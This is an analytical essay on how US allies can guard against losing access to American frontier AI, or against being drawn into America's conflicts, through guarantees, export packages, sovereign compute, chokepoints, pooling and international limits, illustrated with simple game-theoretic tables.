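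The harshest language came in October, when the Commission proposed reserving for European companies some of the radio spectrum that connects phones to satellites. Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, warned European companies of retaliation that would be "very devastating" for them, according to Meduza's *US threatens Europe with ‘devastating’ retaliation if EU restricts SpaceX’s access* (2026). SpaceX, which stood to lose access to that spectrum, warned that the plan could worsen communications in Ukraine. Days earlier, Ukrainian officers had reported restrictions on the military version of SpaceX's satellite service. Trump denied ordering the restrictions, but *The Telegraph*'s sources said he had agreed to a proposal from Elon Musk. Whoever was responsible, the restrictions gave Europeans another argument for having their own satellites.

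There is no public evidence that Washington has threatened South Korea, Japan or Canada for training models or building data centres. Since July 2025 the United States has sought to export chips, models and cloud services to allies as a package, and the administration has little reason to object to a sovereign data centre that uses Nvidia chips. It complains when American companies are excluded. An ally can therefore avoid most of the resentment by building its sovereign AI with American components, but this leaves it unprotected if Washington stops supplying them.

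## What could reduce both fears at once?

A sovereign data centre can limit the harm to an ally if its patron cuts off access to AI, but it doesn't give the patron a new reason to keep its promises or the ally a say in the patron's wars. Governments and researchers have proposed arrangements that might do one or both. Most of those that exist so far are statements of intent, which either side can drop without breaking a law or facing a penalty.

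### Guaranteed access

After the order of June 2026, the obvious request for allies was a promise that Washington would not issue another like it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) suggests modelling the promise on the assurances that governments already seek for energy and defence supplies. Washington would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before acting, exempt them, and owe them a remedy if it broke the terms.

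Published criteria would have let a British hospital judge beforehand how likely it was to lose access to Fable 5, and consultation would have let British ministers make their case before the shutdown. An exemption would have needed preparation because Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities. Woodward and Rogoyski want developers to arrange in advance to keep models available to allied cybersecurity agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders even when other users lose access.

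An equal-treatment rule might protect users outside the United States. If Washington could restrict a model abroad only by restricting it at home too, American customers would share the harm and press for an end to it. Something like this happened by accident in June, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for all its users and the controls lasted 18 days. Once companies can check users' nationality, foreigners could be without a model for much longer before many Americans noticed.

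Congress made a related promise in 1985, after the pipeline dispute with Europe, when it changed export law so that a president could not normally use foreign-policy controls to stop deliveries under existing contracts. The rule had an exception for emergencies and didn't cover national-security controls. The rule ended when Congress repealed most of the law in 2018. A version for AI would have to cover national-security controls, because Washington cited that authority in June.

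The guarantee would still need an exception for emergencies. If someone found a way to turn a model against power grids, no American government would wait for a meeting of allies. But an unlimited exception would make the guarantee worthless. For example, Washington might be allowed to suspend access immediately for two weeks, but have to publish its reasons for any longer suspension. Current US policy is less open. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an executive order of June 2026 provides for the US government to preview certain models before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold determines which models it covers.

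A guarantee reduces an ally's fear of abandonment, but its terms could increase the fear of entrapment. Woodward and Rogoyski expect producers of frontier AI to ask for security commitments or limits on cooperation with China in return. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted terms of this kind. An ally worried about entrapment should therefore try to offer money, electricity or components instead, and keep its China policy out of the contract.

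Woodward and Rogoyski also doubt that allies would fully believe any assurance. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and even after that it could deny the service in a crisis. Europe had been allied with Washington for decades but still built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly out of distrust and partly for the contracts and prestige it promised. The United States initially objected to Galileo but agreed in 2004 to make GPS compatible with it.

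### What the American export programme offers

Washington's own offer to allies is the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created in July 2025. Groups of companies apply to sell complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. They had submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups on 16 November. The department has renamed the programme American SI Exports, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for single deals.

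The benefits go to the sellers, who may get help from American diplomats, faster reviews of export licences and referrals for federal financing. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) says that selection does not guarantee an export licence. An ally that buys a package therefore has no promise that Washington will let it keep using the American technology.

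The rules also favour dependence on American companies. An American company must lead each group, and American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value. In exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply the main hardware or the model, but only for its home country. A Canadian developer's closed model could go into a package for Canada but not into one for Japan. Companies from "countries of concern", which include China, cannot join a group or subcontract for one.

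The June order came less than three weeks before the application deadline. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that it showed the programme's strategy was "no longer relevant to decision makers" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The 78 applications suggest that sellers disagreed, though buyers had more to worry about. The day before the order, Winter-Levy and Tawil had argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that Washington should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft and not merely approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. One way would be to include enforceable guarantees of continued access in the packages, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. Such guarantees would bring the export promotion scheme closer to an alliance commitment.

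### Declarations and memoranda

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, along with 35 countries that had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI. Start Magazine's *All about Pax Silica* notes that Taiwan endorsed the principles through a joint statement without becoming a formal signatory. The group also includes countries that have no defence treaty with the United States, such as Kazakhstan and Qatar.

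Pax Silica has begun to produce projects. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) describes Pax Pass, a planned scheme for members that ship valuable AI goods through Panama. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Such projects could give the United States more reason to keep allied suppliers by making them more useful to it. But the declaration doesn't give anyone a right to American models. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the EU's commitment as working with global partners on AI and supply-chain security. China may also see membership as taking Washington's side.

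Britain's agreement with the United States shows how easily the patron can use a memorandum for pressure. The two governments signed their Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, covering joint AI research, standards, and exports of data centres and models. Technology companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. But ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* reports that the memorandum depended on "substantive progress" in a wider trade deal. The United States paused the technology deal in December 2025. American officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and food restrictions, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025).

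Talks had restarted by February 2026, but Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, found only a partial revival by October. In the meantime, Washington threatened 100% tariffs over digital taxes, and Britain signalled that it might reconsider its digital services tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, Time, 2026). BISI's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* attributes this weakness to unequal dependence, since Britain needed the deal to attract investors while Washington saw Britain as one partner among many.

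The British and American militaries still continued their cooperation. In September 2026 their defence ministries announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems that can work together at sea and in the air, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). Britain was therefore tying its forces more closely to American AI while its access to the best models remained uncertain, which could increase both fears.

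Japan and South Korea signed similar memoranda in October 2025, covering AI exports, standards and research security. Neither protected Japanese or Korean users from the June order. Finland signed one a year later with ten priorities, from chips to Arctic technology, but AiSeek's *US and Finland sign Technology Prosperity Deal spanning 10 named technology priorities* (2026) found no measurable results in its terms. These agreements may still help officials get to know one another and solve small problems early, but they do little for an ally that wants to know what will happen in a serious dispute.

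### Machines under allied law

An ally that already has the machines and the model relies less on its partner's promises. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run AI for its government and essential services on domestically controlled machines for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The country would need substantial hardware even if it could download the model. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, needs a linked system of 64 or more AI chips, according to its developer's guidance.

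Such a fallback would leave a gap in cyber defence. In July 2026, British and American government testers had AI models attack a simulated company network that took 32 steps to penetrate. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

An ally could ask an American company to place a current model in a data centre controlled by a local trustee. Microsoft tried this with ordinary cloud services in Germany, where a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to customers' data from 2016. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for the German service in 2018, as demand moved towards standard services with more features. A trustee could protect an AI model from some foreign orders, but the American company could still stop supplying updates. Washington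 would also worry that someone might steal the weights.

Last year's model might be an acceptable compromise, because Washington would lose less if someone stole it and the ally would still have a usable fallback. The arrangement would give China little new reason for hostility, unless the ally also used the site for American military work. But the ally would still depend on American chips, and Washington can change the terms of their sale. In November 2026 it proposed closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres abroad, including licence requirements for five more countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

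### A say over shared systems

Access to AI does not protect an ally from being drawn into a war, so the ally also needs some control over military systems that use its territory or data. Britain had a physical veto over the 60 American Thor nuclear missiles it hosted between 1958 and 1963, because launching one required both a British and an American officer to turn a key. The veto worked partly because a launch was a single, unmistakable act. An AI system may use an ally's radar data thousands of times a day, too often for an officer to approve each use.

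Written rules can also be weak in practice. NATO's 1962 guidelines on nuclear weapons promised consultation only if time and circumstances allowed. When Washington promised in 1960 to consult Japan, a secret understanding exempted an emergency in Korea. Japan says Washington has never formally asked for such a consultation.

An ally could ask for a veto over the use of its own bases and data, rather than over every decision. For example, instead of banning the use of its radar data in attacks on a rival's territory, it could require one of its officers to approve each attack. The patron's commanders would object if they feared losing a target while they waited, and might build a system that didn't need the ally. Limiting the veto would reduce that risk.

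The worked example at the start shows why allies might ask for access and consultation together. Suppose a guarantee halves p, the patron's readiness to desert an unhelpful ally, and consultation rights halve q, the chance that full support leads to entrapment.

| Arrangement | Best support | Chance of abandonment | Chance of entrapment | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 | 1.9% | 11.3% | 7.5 |
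| Guarantee only | 0.60 | 2.4% | 7.2% | 6.0 |
| Consultation only | 0.86 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 4.3 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.9% | 5.6% | 3.8 |

The guarantee alone leads the ally to reduce its support, which makes it slightly more likely to be abandoned. Consultation alone makes support less dangerous, so the ally offers more of it, and the risks of abandonment and entrapment both fall. Together they halve the ally's expected loss without changing its support, so the patron has little to resent. However, the example overstates the benefit of consultation, because an ally that used its veto would be withholding support when the patron wanted it most.

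### Keeping the chokepoints

Allies could instead make a cut-off harmful to the patron. ASML's machines and South Korea's memory chips already do this to some extent. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest using such strengths to bargain for guarantees in the American export packages. An agreement could commit the ally to steady supplies as long as it keeps its access to models.

An ally's threat to restrict supplies loses value once the ally carries it out. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Korean factories kept running, and the South Korean government paid companies to develop substitutes. By 2022 South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride had fallen by more than four-fifths, though it still bought most of its photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, from Japan. Japan lifted the controls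 in 2023, but they had led to a lasting search for other suppliers, even though both countries are US allies.

Suppose a chokepoint gives an ally protection worth 10 a year and would last ten more years if the ally never used it. Using it would win a concession worth 30 but prompt the patron to find a replacement in five years, so the ally would lose five years of protection, worth 50. The ally should therefore use it only in a dispute worth more than 50 to it. Threatening to withhold lithography machines over a digital tax would be foolish, but the same threat might be believable after a long cut-off from frontier AI.

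Some American officials will see any such threat as a reason to move production home. Mutual dependence also does little to prevent entrapment, as the Dutch have found under American pressure to restrict ASML's sales.

### Pooling among middle powers

A group of allies could share the cost of a fallback. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites reported proposals for the EU to spend €100 billion over five to seven years on AI research modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. That would be €14–20 billion a year, which the four largest American spenders planned to invest every 9 to 13 days in 2026. Pooling money is therefore a more promising way to build a good fallback than to build a rival to the best American models.

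How much allies save by pooling depends on what they share. Suppose each of five allies has a 10% chance a year of losing access and would then need 100 units of compute. If the cut-offs are independent, a common reserve of 200 units is enough in about 99% of years. If Washington cuts off all foreigners at once, as it did in June, the allies need all 500 units. A jointly trained model saves more because every member can run its own copy at the same time. So allies might do best to train a model together, with each keeping enough machines at home to run it.

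Allies could also bargain together. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines AI middle powers as places that have no frontier developer but can influence how companies deploy models in their markets. If several of them required continuity terms in public contracts, American developers would have a commercial reason to lobby Washington for those terms. Refusing together might also reduce entrapment, since several allies would be harder for Washington to punish than one, as in the pipeline dispute.

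Such coalitions are still new. Australia, Canada and India announced a technology partnership at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 (*Indian PM Seeks Global AI Pact at G20*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). In June 2026 Peter Kyle, then Britain's business secretary, proposed a technology partnership with the EU like the one Britain had signed with Washington (Martuscelli, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*, 2026).

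Middle powers can abandon each other too. During the June shutdown Britain asked for an exemption for itself, which would have left the others with a weaker case. A pooled programme would need rules on who gets compute in a shortage and what happens if a member leaves. Canada might also be uneasy about depending on India, since the two had a bitter diplomatic dispute only two years before they announced their partnership.

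### Limits on the most dangerous AI

An international limit on the most dangerous AI development could shrink the American lead, which the other proposals take as given. If the United States could not race ahead to superintelligence, it would need its allies for longer, which should reduce their fear of abandonment. China would have less reason to sabotage an American project, and the United States less reason to attack a Chinese one, so allies would also have less cause to fear entrapment.

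The most prominent current proposal is the "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for on 30 November 2026, to be pursued during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and incidents, and let independent experts check their work. AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors.

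The compact is still an aim without an agreed text, and none of its four points limits training or computing power. The compact might lead to such a limit, since Burnham's main concern was AI that could improve itself without human direction. Independent checks might also reassure allies that an American developer wasn't hiding a dangerous model. But a country could satisfy all four points and keep extending its lead.

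Washington's support for a global AI deal is uncertain. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued under the American presidency in September, focuses on productivity and industrial growth. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker". Britain might have to keep some distance from Washington to be convincing in that role, but it also wants early access to American models. For now, Britain is seeking international agreement before a dedicated AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

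A badly designed limit on AI could worsen the fear of abandonment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 accepted five nuclear powers and asked other members to forgo nuclear weapons, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise to work towards disarmament. An AI treaty that held countries at their current capabilities would likewise preserve the leader's advantage, and might forbid allies from building their own fallback. Allies would need guaranteed access to the leader's AI in exchange for restraint, so they would still depend on their patron keeping its word.

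### Will the patron keep its word?

As allied suppliers become easier to replace, Washington will have less reason to keep even a promise it made sincerely, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

In the next example, the patron gains 6 if it breaks the promise in any year but loses whatever the ally would have contributed. The last column adds a penalty of 3, which might be lost export sales or money the patron had deposited with a neutral bank.

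| Year | Ally's contribution | No penalty | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Patron keeps the promise | Patron keeps the promise |
| 2 | 8 | Patron keeps the promise | Patron keeps the promise |
| 3 | 5 | Patron breaks it | Patron keeps the promise |
| 4 | 4 | Patron breaks it | Patron keeps the promise |
| 5 | 2 | Patron breaks it | Patron breaks it |

The penalty gives the ally two more years, which it could use to build a fallback. The ally should also try to get its chips early, because chips that have already arrived are worth more than a promise of chips in year 5. The patron would prefer to deliver them after it has received the ally's machines and money, so a workable deal would probably have both sides deliver in instalments.

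American law can make commitments to allies harder to break. In December 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO unless two-thirds of the Senate approves or Congress passes a new act. A similar law could require the government to notify Congress before suspending allies' access to AI. Congress could repeal that law, and a president could honour it grudgingly, just as a president can stay in NATO and send little help. But the law would be harder to abandon than the memorandum with Britain, which Washington paused within three months.

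### What has reassured allies before

In *Promises under Pressure* (2020), the political scientist Brian Blankenship used data on American statements of support for allies and found that Washington gave more reassurance to those with better options outside the alliance. This suggests that a sovereign AI programme could win an ally better terms. In the previous section's example, by contrast, the patron responded by becoming more willing to leave. Britain's experience with the hydrogen bomb fits Blankenship's finding.

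Blankenship's *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma* (2023) uses case studies of Cold War alliances to argue that a patron saves money when its allies contribute more, but also loses influence because stronger allies can resist it. Washington therefore pressed some allies hard and spared others, depending on their potential military strength, the threats they shared and how short of resources it was. Pressure worked better when Washington combined threats of abandonment with assurances that it would protect allies who did more. If the same pattern holds for AI, an American demand for chip controls or defence spending should work better when it comes with a guarantee of access to AI than when it comes with only a threat.

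The form of reassurance matters too. In *Trivial Tripwires?* (2022), Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg classify military reassurance by how much it adds to an ally's defence and how strongly it signals resolve. Drawing partly on a survey of European experts, they find that capability matters more than earlier work on small "tripwire" forces had assumed, and that a useful force that is hard to withdraw reassures allies most. In AI, the nearest equivalent would be a good model running on machines the ally controls, whereas a memorandum adds no capability and is easy to withdraw.

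This research covers troops and statements, and a patron that usually wanted to keep its allies. If the United States expected to need its allies much less, it might not respond to their outside options by offering more. The lesson is most likely to hold for the next few years, while Washington still wants Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips and has reason to offer access in return.
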